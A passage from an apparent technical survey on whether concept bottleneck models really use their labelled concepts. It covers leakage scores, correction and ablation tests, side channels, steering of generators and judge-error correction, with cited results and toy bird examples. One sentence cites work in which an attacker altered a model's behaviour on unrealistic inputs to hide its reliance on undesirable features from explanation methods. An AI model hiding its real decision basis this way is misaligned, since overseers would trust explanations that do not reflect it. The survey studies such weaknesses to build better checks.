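Some concepts are related in reality, as red wings and red tails may be, so the score counts only how much more closely the units are related than the concepts are.

Parisini and colleagues tested whether the leakage scores predict how models behave under intervention. They trained a fresh head on true concept values, gave the same values to each model's own head, and took the difference in accuracy. The fresh head serves as the baseline because the true concepts cannot fully solve some tasks. Two models of rendered 3D shapes both had 100% concept and task accuracy, but when given true values, one matched the fresh head and the other fell 67 points short. The models differed only in how much weight training placed on concepts, and the leakage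 scores distinguished between them.

Across eight settings, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on the 3D shapes, with 0.72 on birds. It was statistically significant in every setting, though barely in one. The correlations for interconcept leakage were mostly lower. An older measure, which trains extra networks to predict one concept from another's unit, showed no correlation on skin lesions, and its value was well above zero even for hard models. The new scores are clearly better, but a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation, so they cannot replace the intervention on medical images. They also measure the information a unit carries, whether or not the head uses it.

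Parisini and colleagues treat a poor correction result as proof of leakage and a good one as weak evidence that there is none. Their reading of good results is well supported, but a poor result doesn't prove leakage, because badly chosen replacement values can also spoil a correction, as they did in the joint bird model of Koh and colleagues.

In the same experiments, a weak concept penalty encouraged leakage, as did a unit that could express more than its concept required. Strengthening the penalty reduced leakage but never removed it. Leaving relevant concepts off the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a head too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9. Parisini and colleagues illustrate the missing-concept problem with a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the biopsy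 concepts record. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in a unit such as "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

Moreau and colleagues have since turned concepts-task leakage into a training penalty. In a preliminary study of news articles with photographs, they found that units with more concepts-task leakage also had more interconcept leakage, so they penalise only concepts-task leakage. They report large reductions in leakage, but they measure them with the same scores, one of which the penalty trains the model to lower. An intervention would be more independent evidence that leakage had fallen.

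### Concept embeddings and training with corrections

In a *concept embedding model*, the encoder computes two vectors for concept j from each input, a "present" vector z_j⁺ and an "absent" vector z_j⁻, and from them a probability p_j that the concept is present. The head reads the mixture

z_j = p_j z_j⁺ + (1 − p_j) z_j⁻.

The concept labels supervise only p_j. To intervene, the experimenter sets p_j to 1 or 0, so the head receives one of the two vectors unmixed. The encoder computed both vectors from the photograph, so the one the head receives can still encode the species. In the toy example, a "present" vector computed from a bird of species B may encode "red wing, species B". Correcting the unit then does no damage, because the species information is still there.

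These models depend heavily on that information. Parisini and colleagues note that when the method's designers removed up to 90% of the concepts on the bird data, task accuracy stayed essentially the same. On MPI3D, Almudévar and colleagues found that the vectors contained more information about the withheld properties (43%) than the internal state of a network trained without concepts did (35%).

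Concept embedding models respond only mildly to corrections unless they are trained with them. Training therefore usually sets each p_j to its true value with a fixed probability, so that the head learns to predict well from corrected concepts. This helps users, but it also gives the model another way to pass the test. For a photograph of a red-winged bird, the true value always selects the "present" vector, so the encoder can put clear information about the species into that vector and little into the "absent" one. A correction then improves the prediction by giving the head clearer information about the species, even if the head does not use the fact that the wing is red.

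Parisini and colleagues call this *alignment leakage*. They found that the vector matching the concept's true value was more informative about the task than the other vector on the bird data and an artificial tabular dataset, especially in models with strong concept supervision and frequent corrections during training. They did not find this on their two sets of artificial images or on skin lesions. They suggest that effects of this kind may help explain why such models often do well under correction, but this does not show that they are the main reason.

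Setting a concept to the wrong value would not show whether the head uses the concept itself or other information in the vector. The wrong value selects the less informative vector, so accuracy falls in either case. A better test would give the head a "present" vector computed from another red-winged bird.

### Robots with a missing concept

With real photographs, it is hard to tell which concept a model lacks or what it uses instead. Skirzyński and colleagues removed this uncertainty with their generated robots, which a model has to sort into two types. One of the relevant concepts is whether the feet are pointy or flat. Each kind of foot comes in five varieties, and only six of the ten appear in training.

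The researchers compared two lists of concepts. The complete list contains foot shape itself. The incomplete list has one concept for each of the six varieties of foot seen in training, as an annotator might have written it. In testing, 40% of the robots have one of the other four varieties. For these robots, all the foot concepts on the incomplete list are false, so even perfect corrections give the head no information about whether the feet are pointy.

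The table shows accuracy before any correction and after correcting every concept the model was unsure of. An ordinary network without concepts scored 88%.

| Model | Complete list, before | Complete list, after | Incomplete list, before | Incomplete list, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 84.5% | 92.0% | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Concept embedding | 84.2% | 89.2% | 85.8% | 87.6% |
| Probabilistic | 86.8% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 86.1% |
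| Energy-based | 87.3% | 91.0% | 74.0% | 84.3% |

With the complete list, corrections lifted every model above the ordinary network. With the incomplete list, none overtook it, although three of the designs can pass information beyond the listed concepts to the head. Because the missing concept was known, Skirzyński and colleagues could look for a separate cause in each:

- The concept embedding model did encode the missing foot shape. A simple classifier trained on the vectors of robots with unfamiliar feet recovered it 99% of the time. But classifiers trained on robots with familiar feet scored only between 30% and 90% on the unfamiliar ones. The information was there in a form that a head trained on familiar feet could not read.
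- The probabilistic model represents each concept as a cloud of possible vectors. An intervention replaces the vector computed from the image with a fixed, learned one for "present" or "absent". For a concept that the encoder cannot recognise, the two fixed vectors are nearly identical, so a correction discards what the image provided and adds almost nothing.
- The energy-based model uses one encoding of the image for both concepts and task. Retraining it without the concept objective raised accuracy by 8 points, which suggests that learning an incomplete list had made the encoding worse for the task.

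These results make it less likely that leakage will make up for a missing concept, because the extra information was either hard to use on new inputs or lost in the correction.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested directly for the fault in the toy classifier. They took models trained on concepts that software had chosen or labelled, and corrected the concepts to their true values. Nearly all the models became less accurate. The accuracy of a standard model with machine-labelled concepts fell from 72% to 54%, little better than chance. The researchers then rounded each model's own concept scores to yes or no. This changed none of the model's answers about the concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount. They found the same drop on two real datasets.

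They conclude that the models rely on leaked information, which any intervention destroys. This is probably right, but rounding also gives the head more extreme values than it usually receives, which alone could cause errors. Retraining the head on rounded values would help separate the two explanations, since a new head can adapt to extreme values but cannot recover information that the rounding removed. The test is still useful because it needs no true concept labels.

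### Random concepts

If a head can find useful information in units regardless of their labels, it should also work with units that have no meaning. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, using bottlenecks added to trained networks. The network stays fixed, each concept score is a weighted sum of its internal values, and a new head is trained on the scores. When the researchers drew the weights for these sums at random, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, rose with the number of random "concepts" and approached that of the original network. Models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with the same number of random ones.

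The explanation is mostly algebra. A network's internal state may be a long list of numbers that vary in only m independent ways. Each random concept's score gives one equation in those m unknowns. With at least m equations, the head can recover the original state and classify from it. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove exact recovery is possible when the states lie in a flat m-dimensional space and the scores are reversible. Real networks meet these conditions only approximately, but the experiments suggest that approximate recovery is enough.

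*Concept Flow Models* (2026) reports a similar control on CIFAR-10. Random concepts raised the accuracy of standard bottlenecks, while a design that spreads the decision over a tree of smaller bottlenecks limited the gain. The control shows that accuracy would be much the same if the trained concepts were meaningless, so high task accuracy is no evidence that a model's concepts match their labels. It does not show that trained concepts are meaningless.

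Schmalwasser and colleagues also devised a reverse form of concept intervention. They gave the model's own concept values to an ideal head, which applies the correct rule from concepts to classes, instead of giving true values to the trained head. They used pictures of single objects with a known shape, colour and texture. When the concepts came from visually different training pictures, the trained head was right 100% of the time and the ideal head 21%. When an object detector supplied the concept labels, the trained head was again right 100% of the time, while the ideal head was right 4% of the time, barely above chance.

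In that last case, the units still agreed with the truth 85% of the time. The detector often missed concepts, but an output of "absent" is correct for every picture that lacks the concept. The trained head had learned to use whatever the units did track. Schmalwasser and colleagues distinguish this fault from leakage, and either can occur without the other. The ideal head mainly reveals units whose stated values are wrong. It would not detect a difference between 0.95 and 0.75 if it treats both as "present".

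### The case for leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga, who helped develop concept embedding models, argues that eliminating leakage is the wrong goal. Concept lists for real tasks are almost always incomplete, so a model that uses only the listed concepts must be less accurate. He cut the list for the bird data from 112 concepts to 22 and compared two models. An independently trained bottleneck, which leaks very little, identified 48% of the birds. A hybrid with 500 additional unlabelled activations identified 73%, with almost the same concept accuracy, and also did better when its concept predictions were corrected.

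He grants that some leaky models stop responding to corrections when concepts are missing. He calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Suppose that the representation of each concept splits into a part that an intervention sets, s_j, and a remainder, r_j. Write r for all the remainders together, and c for all the listed concepts. *Sufficiency* requires the remainders to hold everything about the answer that the concepts leave out:

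I(t; r | c) ≈ I(t; x | c).

*Localization* requires s_j to contribute what concept j itself would contribute:

I(t; s_j | r_j, z_other) ≈ I(t; c_j | c_other).

To encourage both, he adds the same kind of training term as Marcou and colleagues, which penalizes wrong predictions made after every concept is set to its true value. The lowest loss any head can reach on this term is H(t | c, r) = H(t | c) − I(t; r | c). The data fix H(t | c), so lowering this minimum means raising I(t; r | c), which is sufficiency.

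This proof assumes that interventions are already localized. He hypothesizes that localization arises because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the value that the intervention supplies is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. The experiments partly support this hypothesis. With the extra term, several models that had ignored corrections, including the hybrid, began to respond to them.

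He also applied the term to an ordinary network, overwriting 22 of its neurons with true concept values during training. He didn't train these neurons to predict concepts, yet the network learned to respond to corrections. Given one photograph with a concept and one without, the matching neuron ranked them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 94% for his bottleneck models. Espinosa Zarlenga sees this as evidence that localization can emerge by itself. As with the networks that Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned, though, a good correction curve is weak evidence about the labels, especially since the extra term trains the model on the correction test.

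The critics say that leakage makes a model uninterpretable. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this claim cannot be tested without a definition of interpretability. That is a fair criticism of much of the literature, but the claims implied by a label are specific enough to test, and the head claim is false for the leaky classifier however interpretability is defined.

Part of the dispute comes from how broadly he uses the word "leakage", which for him includes side channels. His main example, the hybrid, keeps its extra information in separate activations, so its 22 labelled units could be entirely free of it. Almudévar and colleagues, on the critics' side, suggest a similar approach as future work. They would add a variable for whatever the concepts miss, so that the labelled units can stay minimal. The two positions are therefore compatible for models that keep the extra information separate.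 They conflict over models like the toy classifier, where one number carries both the concept and the species, and over concept embeddings, where one vector carries both the concept and the extra information.

Espinosa Zarlenga makes a good case to anyone who only wants accurate predictions that improve with correction. He also points out that a model without leakage also gives only partial explanations when concepts are missing, and that these are still useful. But a user needs to know how partial an explanation is. Espinosa Zarlenga's evidence on this is a comparison of the five activations with the largest weights for each species in the hybrid and in the independent model. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same. The average was 4.5 for two independent models trained from different starting points, and only 2.0 for the independent model and a hybrid without the extra training term.

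This shows that the labelled units have the largest weights in the hybrid. But 500 smaller weights can add up to more than five large ones, and the 25-point gap in accuracy between the two models suggests that the unlabelled activations matter a great deal before any correction. To measure how much a prediction depends on the unlabelled activations, or on any labelled unit, an experimenter has to remove them.

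## Removing a concept

Ablation is the most direct test for bypass, because if the output stays the same without the "red wing" unit, it did not depend on that unit. Ablation also requires no concept annotations. But the head still needs a number in the unit's place, and the result depends on which number the experimenter supplies.

### What to put in the unit's place

Most ablations use one of three replacements, each an intervention do(z_j = v) with a different v:

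- *Zero ablation* sets v to 0.
- *Mean ablation* sets v to the unit's average over a reference set of inputs.
- *Resample ablation* sets v to the value that the unit took on another input, drawn at random, and averages the results over many draws.

Suppose the sound bird classifier gives "red wing" a score of exactly 1 or 0 and always picks the right pair of species. The table shows how often it still picks the right pair after each replacement.

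| Replacement | Half of the birds have red wings | One bird in ten has red wings |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 50% | 90% |
| Mean | Unclear, since 0.5 lies on the border | 90% |
| Resample | 50% | 82% |

The head relies entirely on this unit to choose the pair, yet the loss ranges from 10 to 50 points. When red wings are rare, zeroing the unit spoils the prediction for every red-winged bird but changes nothing for the other birds, because the unit's value for them was already 0. In a linear head, replacing the unit's value z_j with v changes the score of class k by w_kj(v − z_j), where w_kj is the weight from unit j to that class. With v = 0, the change is −w_kj z_j, which is 0 whenever z_j is 0, even if the absence of red ruled out species A and B.

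Resampling lowers accuracy more in the second column because it sometimes inserts false information, such as a score of 1 for a brown-winged bird. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also lists optimal ablation, which inserts the constant that minimises the model's loss. Here, any score below 0.5 would do that and give 90% accuracy. So of the 18 points lost under resampling, 10 come from missing information and 8 from false information. The randomly drawn value also has to be unrelated to the input under test, because a value taken from an altered version of the same input may still reveal information about it (*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, 2024).

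Zero is the most popular replacement and the hardest to interpret. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls it an arbitrary value, with no reason to expect it to be neutral. In a designed unit, zero often has a meaning, which depends on the unit's scale. Take a unit labelled "positive sentiment":

| Scale of the unit | What zero means |
|---|---|
| Probability from 0 to 1 | Negated: the text is certainly not positive |
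| Score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) | Absent: the text expresses no sentiment either way |
| Logit | Unknown: the model gives "positive" a 50% chance |

Only the last of these resembles removal. Shin and colleagues used a black tern with its wings out of view to show the harm in confusing "unknown" with "absent".

An unknown value may be one that the head was never trained on. A head trained on true yes-or-no values has received only 0 and 1, so its response to 0.5 is unreliable. For such a unit, no single value is both neutral and present in the training data. Resampling comes closest, since each draw is a value used in training and the draws balance out on average, but it can still produce a combination that was not in the training data, such as a red wing on an otherwise brown bird.

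Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, give two reasons to distrust deletion scores, which rate an explanation by how much the model degrades when the most important concepts are deleted. First, the value that replaces a concept must remove it completely without affecting any other concept, and the usual choices do not guarantee this. Second, the altered internal state may be unlike any that real inputs produce, and a highly non-linear model behaves unpredictably there. They cite work in which an attacker changed a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on undesirable features from explanation methods that use such inputs.

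Kumar and Ahuja study explanations of already trained networks, using concepts that an algorithm discovered. They take these two arguments from research on input features and do not test deletion scores themselves. The first problem is milder for designed units because the experimenter knows which unit to overwrite, although other units may still carry the same information. The second problem is just as serious for designed units.

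In ordinary trained networks, the choice of ablation method sometimes changes the result. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) looked for the smallest set of components that could still do a task, and had to keep more of them with zero ablation than with mean ablation. The paper's explanation is that zeroing an irrelevant component can push later, relevant components outside their normal range, so the irrelevant one looks necessary. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024), by contrast, halving a component's activations changed an image classifier's outputs in much the same way as zeroing them. A linear head should suffer less from the out-of-range problem than a deep one, because it has no later layers to disturb. Reporting results from two kinds of ablation would check this with little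 extra work.

### Removing the top units, or everything else

Two scores summarise ablations of whole groups of units. Let p be the model's confidence in its original output, and T the set of units that the explanation ranks highest. Write p(without T) for the confidence after removing those units, and p(only T) for the confidence after removing all the others. Then

comprehensiveness = [p − p(without T)] / p,

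sufficiency = [p − p(only T)] / p.

Comprehensiveness is the fraction by which the model's confidence falls when the top units are removed, and sufficiency is the fraction by which it falls when only those units are kept. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. If confidence in species A falls from 0.90 to 0.45 without the top units, and to 0.81 with only those units, comprehensiveness is 0.5 and sufficiency is 0.1.

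Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) applied these scores to prototypes in an early paper, *Proto-lm*. DeYoung and colleagues had defined the scores for the words of a text. Proto-lm adds a layer of prototype vectors to a language model, compares each input with every prototype, and classifies the input from a weighted sum of the similarities. Each prototype's label is the training text closest to it. Xie and colleagues removed prototypes by setting their weights in the sum to zero, and measured confidence by the output logit.

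On four language tasks, they removed or kept between 1% and 50% of the prototypes. Comprehensiveness generally rose as they removed more of the most similar prototypes, and the sufficiency score generally fell as they kept more of them. Removing the least similar prototypes had relatively little effect. They take these trends as evidence that the prototypes are faithful to the model's decisions.

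The comparison is easy to pass. The head sums similarities multiplied by weights, so removing the largest similarities tends to change the sum more than removing the smallest. Removing the same number of randomly chosen prototypes would have been a more demanding control.

Both scores can also understate a unit's importance when units overlap. If "red wing" and "red tail" nearly always occur together, the head may need only one of them. Removing either one alone then has little effect, and only removing both shows that the head depends on the information.

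### Whether a drop in accuracy supports the label

Some papers go further and treat a drop in accuracy as evidence that the concepts explain the decision. In *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts*, Sarkar, Vijaykeerthy and colleagues (2021) scaled each concept value to between 0 and 1, set every value above a threshold to zero, and predicted the class from what remained. They took lower accuracy as a sign of more faithful explanations. The table compares a standard concept bottleneck model with two versions of their own model, one trained with concept labels and one without.

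| | Animals, before | Animals, after | Birds, before | Birds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 81.6% | 40.3% | 64.2% | 36.1% |
| Their design, with concept labels | 83.3% | 35.9% | 62.6% | 32.6% |
| Their design, without concept labels | 79.3% | 37.6% | 61.5% | 34.4% |

The version without concept labels lost 42 points on the animals and 27 on the birds, compared with 41 and 28 for the standard bottleneck. Nobody had assigned a meaning to the units in the unlabelled version, so a drop of this size can hardly be evidence that a unit means what its label says.

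Their design also shows that the test can miss a bypass. The main prediction comes from an ordinary classifier that does not use the concepts. A second classifier, trained to agree with the first, predicts the class from the concepts. With concept labels, the two agree on about 96% of the birds. The test zeroes the second classifier's inputs and measures its accuracy. This would not change the main prediction, so the reported drop in accuracy does not reveal that the main prediction bypasses the concepts.

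Wang, Hou and Chen (2024), in *Concept Complement Bottleneck Model for Interpretable Medical Image Diagnosis*, used the same kind of test on skin photographs, breast ultrasound and lung scans. They reset every concept score above a threshold to zero and lowered the threshold step by step. At low thresholds, the model ranked diseased above healthy cases no better than chance (an area under the curve of 50%). They conclude that the model relies heavily on its concept scores and that its explanations are therefore faithful.

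The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not follow. Once the threshold is low enough to erase nearly every score, the head receives almost the same input for every patient, so no head could tell the patients apart. The fall to 50% confirms that the image affects the diagnosis only through the scores, but it would occur whatever the scores represented.

The toy classifiers show the same thing. We set "red wing" to zero for 100 photographs, 25 of each species, with every bird in its usual surroundings. We count an output as correct if it falls in the right pair of species.

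| Classifier | Before | After zeroing "red wing" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 100% | 50% |
| Misgrounded (computes the unit from the water) | 100% | 50% |
| Leaky (0.95 for species A, 0.75 for B) | 100% | 50% |
| Bypassed (uses the side channel) | 100% | About 100% |

Ablation singles out the bypassed classifier but cannot distinguish among the other three. If the experimenter scored exact species instead, the leaky classifier could even look best because it has more accuracy to lose. It identifies A and B perfectly from its hidden code, while the sound classifier uses only bill and tail.

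The calculation doesn't use the labels, so renaming the unit from "red wing" to "water", or shuffling the texts attached to proto-lm's prototypes, would leave every number unchanged. Kumar and Ahuja propose a sanity check that exposes this kind of weakness: a faithfulness score should get worse as more of an explanation is replaced with random values. Two earlier scores failed it. One stayed perfect after they randomised the importance of each concept, and one version of the other was better for a fully random explanation than for a perfect one. The drop after zeroing would fail a similar check in which the labels were randomised.

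### Removing one concept and checking the rest

A selective ablation asks for a particular pattern of damage:

1. List the distinctions that should depend on concept j and those that should not, using a standard from outside the model.
2. Remove unit j, and measure the loss on both lists.
3. Remove randomly chosen units instead, matching their number and the size of the change, and measure both losses again.

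The unit passes if removing it damages the first list, spares the second, and damages the first more than random removals do. Without the random control, a fragile head that fails after any disturbance could appear to depend on this unit in particular.

If the bird classifier is sound, removing "red wing" should destroy the distinction between red-winged and brown-winged species. But the order of the scores for A and B should stay the same, because it depends on bill and tail. The leaky classifier would fail this test, because its "red wing" unit also carries the code for telling A from B. Selective ablation can therefore detect leakage that plain ablation misses. The misgrounded classifier would still pass, because its head uses the water signal only to separate the two pairs.

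Lovering and Pavlick (2022) ran a similar test in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, though their main results include no random removals. They generated images in 18 classes with invented names. Each class combines one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. For example, a "dax" is a horizontal arrangement of smooth ovals. They tested five image encoders, three of them pretrained.

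These encoders had no designed units, so Lovering and Pavlick had to locate the concepts after training. For each concept they trained a linear detector on the encoder's output. To remove a concept, they found the direction that best separated its values and flattened the output along it. They then ran two tests:

- *Modularity.* After the removal of layout, the layout detector should do no better than chance, while the shape and edge detectors should stay above 75%. The encoders largely passed, with more variation when the detectors had trained on few classes.
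- *Causality.* A separate linear classifier predicts the class. After the removal of layout, its answers should have the right layout only a third of the time, but still have the right shape and edge. Every encoder failed. Accuracy on the removed concept stayed far above chance.

Removing more directions did not help, because performance then deteriorated on every concept, including those that should have survived.

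One explanation is that the class predictor used a different part of the representation from the detectors, which would resemble bypass. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network might represent "horizontal oval" as a separate symbol from "horizontal" and "oval". They found that the simple concepts became readable in earlier layers than the classes did. But until the final layer, a classifier built from the concept detectors and one trained directly on the classes mostly made mistakes on different images. Lovering and Pavlick call this result inconclusive.

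The removal may also have failed. The method erases only linear information, and the reported results use only its first step. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the flaw is in the representation or the ablation. A designed unit reduces this uncertainty because the designer has fixed where the concept should be. If the output still tracks layout after the "layout" unit is removed, some other unit or path must be supplying that information.

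### Removing the labelled units or the side channel

In a model with a side channel, the experimenter can remove either the concepts or the side channel and compare the losses. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, removed the concepts by replacing all of an image's concept predictions with those from another random image, which keeps the combination of concepts realistic. In a separate run, they randomised the side channel. They also inserted true concept values, as in a correction test.

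The table shows accuracy for three designs: a bottleneck without a side channel, a plain side-channel model, and a side-channel model trained with a penalty on information shared by the concepts and the side channel. The bird images have the usual species-level labels. For CIFAR-100, the concepts are 20 broad categories of five classes each, so the concepts alone cannot determine the class.

| | Intact | Random concepts | Random side channel | True concepts |
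|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, no side channel | 75% | 2% | – | 99% |
| Birds, plain side channel | 79% | 75% | 4% | 93% |
| Birds, penalised side channel | 76% | 19% | 44% | 96% |
| CIFAR-100, no side channel | 11% | 1% | – | 20% |
| CIFAR-100, plain side channel | 60% | 59% | 2% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100, penalised side channel | 60% | 8% | 11% | 83% |

The bird concepts are sufficient to identify the species, so a model that used them properly would drop to chance with random concepts and lose nothing with a random side channel. The plain model did almost the reverse, losing 4 points of accuracy with random concepts and 75 with a random side channel.

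Yet supplying true concept values raised the same model's accuracy from 79% to 93%, so the correction test alone would have suggested that it used its concepts well. Correct concepts can probably change the prediction when the side channel is uncertain, while a confident side channel overrides wrong concepts. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that correction alone cannot show whether a side-channel model relies on its concepts. Kumar and Ahuja write that building an explanation into a model removes the need to check its faithfulness, but the plain side-channel model is a counterexample.

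The penalty greatly reduced the bird model's dependence on the side channel, but randomising that channel still lowered accuracy by 32 points. On CIFAR-100, removing either the concepts or the side channel eliminated most of the penalised model's accuracy. This is expected if the concepts supply the broad category and the side channel picks the class within it. The two losses, 52 and 49 points, cannot be read as shares of the prediction because they add up to more than the model's original 60% accuracy.

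A side channel needs no ablation if its value is the same for every input, because replacing that value with its mean or a random draw changes nothing. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* checked for this in its own design, which gives the side channel one node per class. In a dataset of clothing images, the concepts fully identify trousers but cannot separate shirts from T-shirts. The trousers node barely varied, but the shirt and T-shirt nodes varied a lot. In a dataset of faces, the only side-channel node had a variance of 0.0. A node that varies may still have little influence, so the shirt and T-shirt nodes would need an ablation to show how much the head uses them.

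## Setting a concept in a generator and judging what it produces

When the head is a classifier, the experimenter can compare its output with a right answer. A generator produces a picture or a text, and many different outputs would usually be acceptable. The experimenter therefore needs a judge to decide whether an output has the labelled property. The judge may be a person, a classifier or a language model. Researchers often call this kind of intervention *steering*, and a full test has four steps:

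1. Generate a set of outputs without intervening.
2. Set unit j to the chosen value v, and generate again from the same starting points.
3. Have the judge score both sets for the labelled property. The difference is the on-target effect.
4. Have the judge score both sets for everything that should have stayed the same, including overall quality. Any difference is an off-target effect.

The last step is harder for texts than for pictures. With a picture, the experimenter can hold the other latent variables fixed and compare the two versions directly. In a text, one changed word affects all the words after it, so two texts may differ almost everywhere even if steering has no systematic side effects. The experimenter therefore has to compare how often other properties occur across many steered and unsteered texts.

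### Why a row of pictures is weak evidence

In the oldest version of the test, the *latent traversal*, readers judge the images themselves. The researcher encodes an image, moves one latent variable through a range of values while holding the others fixed, and decodes the result at each step. For a "red wing" unit, the resulting row of images should show the same bird's wing turning from brown to red. Papers on disentangled autoencoders have long presented such rows, and an early example varies the lighting neurons of the Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network.

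A traversal shows that the unit can have the intended effect on the chosen image, but not how often it has that effect on other images. Suppose the unit turns the wing red for only one bird in five. A researcher who tries 20 birds will get about four convincing rows, which is enough to fill a figure. Readers also know the label, so they look at the wing and may not notice that the beak has grown thicker. Researchers can avoid both problems by testing a random sample of images and scoring properties other than the labeled one.

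### Generators with an unlabelled channel

Generators can have a side channel too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the concept bottleneck generative models that Ismail and others introduced in 2024. In these models, the decoder receives the known concepts and a vector of unknown, unlabelled ones. If that vector also carried the wing colour, the decoder could take the colour from it instead of from the "red wing" unit.

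An *orthogonality loss* is meant to prevent this. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses the same loss, which minimises the cosine similarity between the vector for the known concepts and the vector for the unknown ones to keep the unknown concepts from being mere transformations of the known ones.

The loss can reach zero without achieving that aim. Let s record whether the wing is red, and suppose the known vector is (s, 0) and the unknown vector is (0, s). The two are always at right angles, so their cosine similarity is zero, yet both carry the wing colour and the decoder could take it from either. Madsen and colleagues use a different penalty in their own model, based on how the two vectors vary together across many inputs. It would detect the duplication in this example, because the two copies of s rise and fall together, but it detects only linear relationships.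 A low penalty of either kind therefore cannot replace a steering test.

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* reports such a test for text. The researchers set one concept neuron to a high value and scored how often the generated text changed to match. An adversarial part of the training discourages the unlabelled neurons from encoding the concepts. Steering worked little better than random generation without this part, and adding it made steering work much better. The concept neurons evidently had little control over the text when the model could get the same information from the unlabelled neurons.

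### A judge from outside the model

A model with concept units usually has its own concept classifiers, but using them to judge its output can be misleading, as Bing and Shao (2026) show in *The Illusion of Control*. They trained language models to write reviews with a chosen sentiment, gender, cuisine and tense. Each of these four properties has its own unit, a vector of 32 numbers, and a classifier that predicts the property from that vector. During training, an encoder computes the vectors from an existing review. To generate a new review, the user has to supply the vectors some other way.

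Bing and Shao compared two ways of doing so. In the first, they searched for vectors that the model's own classifiers would assign to the wanted properties. In the second, they trained a small network to predict the average vectors that the encoder produces for reviews with those properties. They then used separate classifiers to evaluate the finished texts. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four properties, for which chance is about 42.5%.

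| Language model | Vectors found by search | Predicted average vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 43.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium, 355 million | 46.9% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 45.3% | 64.2% |
| LLaMA 3.2, 1 billion | 41.5% | 76.1% |

The search found vectors that satisfied the model's own classifiers, so an experimenter relying on those classifiers would have reported a success. But the texts were at chance level, and a language model acting as judge rated none of 20 samples as a fluent review. The two columns use different test sets. The search was tested on combinations of properties that the model had seen in training, and the averages on a combination it had not seen, which should if anything favour the search. Bing and Shao found the same ordering when they tested both on the same set.

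The generator was the same in both columns, so the low scores came from the inserted values. The vectors found by search lay more than three times as far from the centre of the encoder's usual range as the vector of a typical review. In the LLaMA model, they disturbed the generator's internal state about 40 times as strongly. When Bing and Shao added a penalty to the search for leaving the usual range, accuracy rose to 57% on GPT-2 and 53% on LLaMA. A failed steering test therefore does not prove that the head does not use a unit, just as a flat correction curve did not prove it in the bird models of Koh and colleagues. The same risk applies to other generators when interventions are chosen by optimisation, as in one method for images in *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025).

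An outside judge can still have the same faults as the model. Suppose a generator's "red wing" unit actually adds water to the picture, and the judge is a classifier trained on photographs in which red-winged birds usually appear over water. The classifier may then label brown birds on ponds as red-winged. A judge trained on different data, or a person looking only at the wing, would be a better choice.

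### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the experimenter knows how often the judge is wrong, they can correct for it. Let p be the true share of outputs with the property and q the share in which the judge reports it. Write a for the judge's detection rate on outputs that have the property, and b for its false alarm rate on outputs that lack it. Then

q = a p + b (1 − p), and so p = (q − b) / (a − b).

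A judge might detect the property in 90% of the outputs that have it and also report it in 20% of those that lack it. If that judge reports the property in 62% of steered outputs, the true rate is (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 60%.

The judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but they still distort comparisons with unsteered outputs. If 10% of the unsteered outputs have the property, the judge will report it in 27% of them, and a true gain of 50 percentage points will look like 35. Correcting for these errors also magnifies chance variation. With 100 outputs, the usual 95% margin is about 10 points either way on the observed rate and about 14 on the corrected rate, even if the judge's error rates are known exactly.

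Steering can also change the judge's error rates. A steered text may repeat words associated with a concept without saying anything coherent. If such texts raise the judge's false alarm rate from 20% to 50%, the same 62% implies a true rate of only (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 30%. The error rates therefore have to be estimated from a sample of steered outputs like the ones under test, labeled by people.

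### What Steerling-8B guarantees by design

Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model, has far more labelled concepts than earlier concept bottleneck generators. It writes by filling in masked positions, in blocks of 64 tokens, instead of producing one token after another. Just before the output layer, the concept module splits the model's internal state h into three parts:

h = Σ_i z_i d_i + u + e.

Here z_i is the unit for concept i, a probability between 0 and 1, and d_i is a direction the model has learned for that concept. The second part, u, is a similar sum over the unlabelled concepts, and e is the residual. Together, u and e form the side channel. The score of a possible next token y is h · w_y, where w_y is that token's weight vector in the output layer, so each concept contributes z_i (d_i · w_y) to the score.

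Madsen and colleagues call an attribution *faithful* if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* requires the contributions to predict the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance. *Validity* requires the intervention to produce a state the model was trained to handle, such as a concept value within its normal range.

Setting one unit, z_i, to v while holding everything else fixed changes the token's score by exactly (v − z_i)(d_i · w_y). If d_i · w_y is 2, raising the unit from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the score by 1.6. The formula applies only to the immediate score, because if the intervention changes which token is generated, it also changes the context for later tokens.

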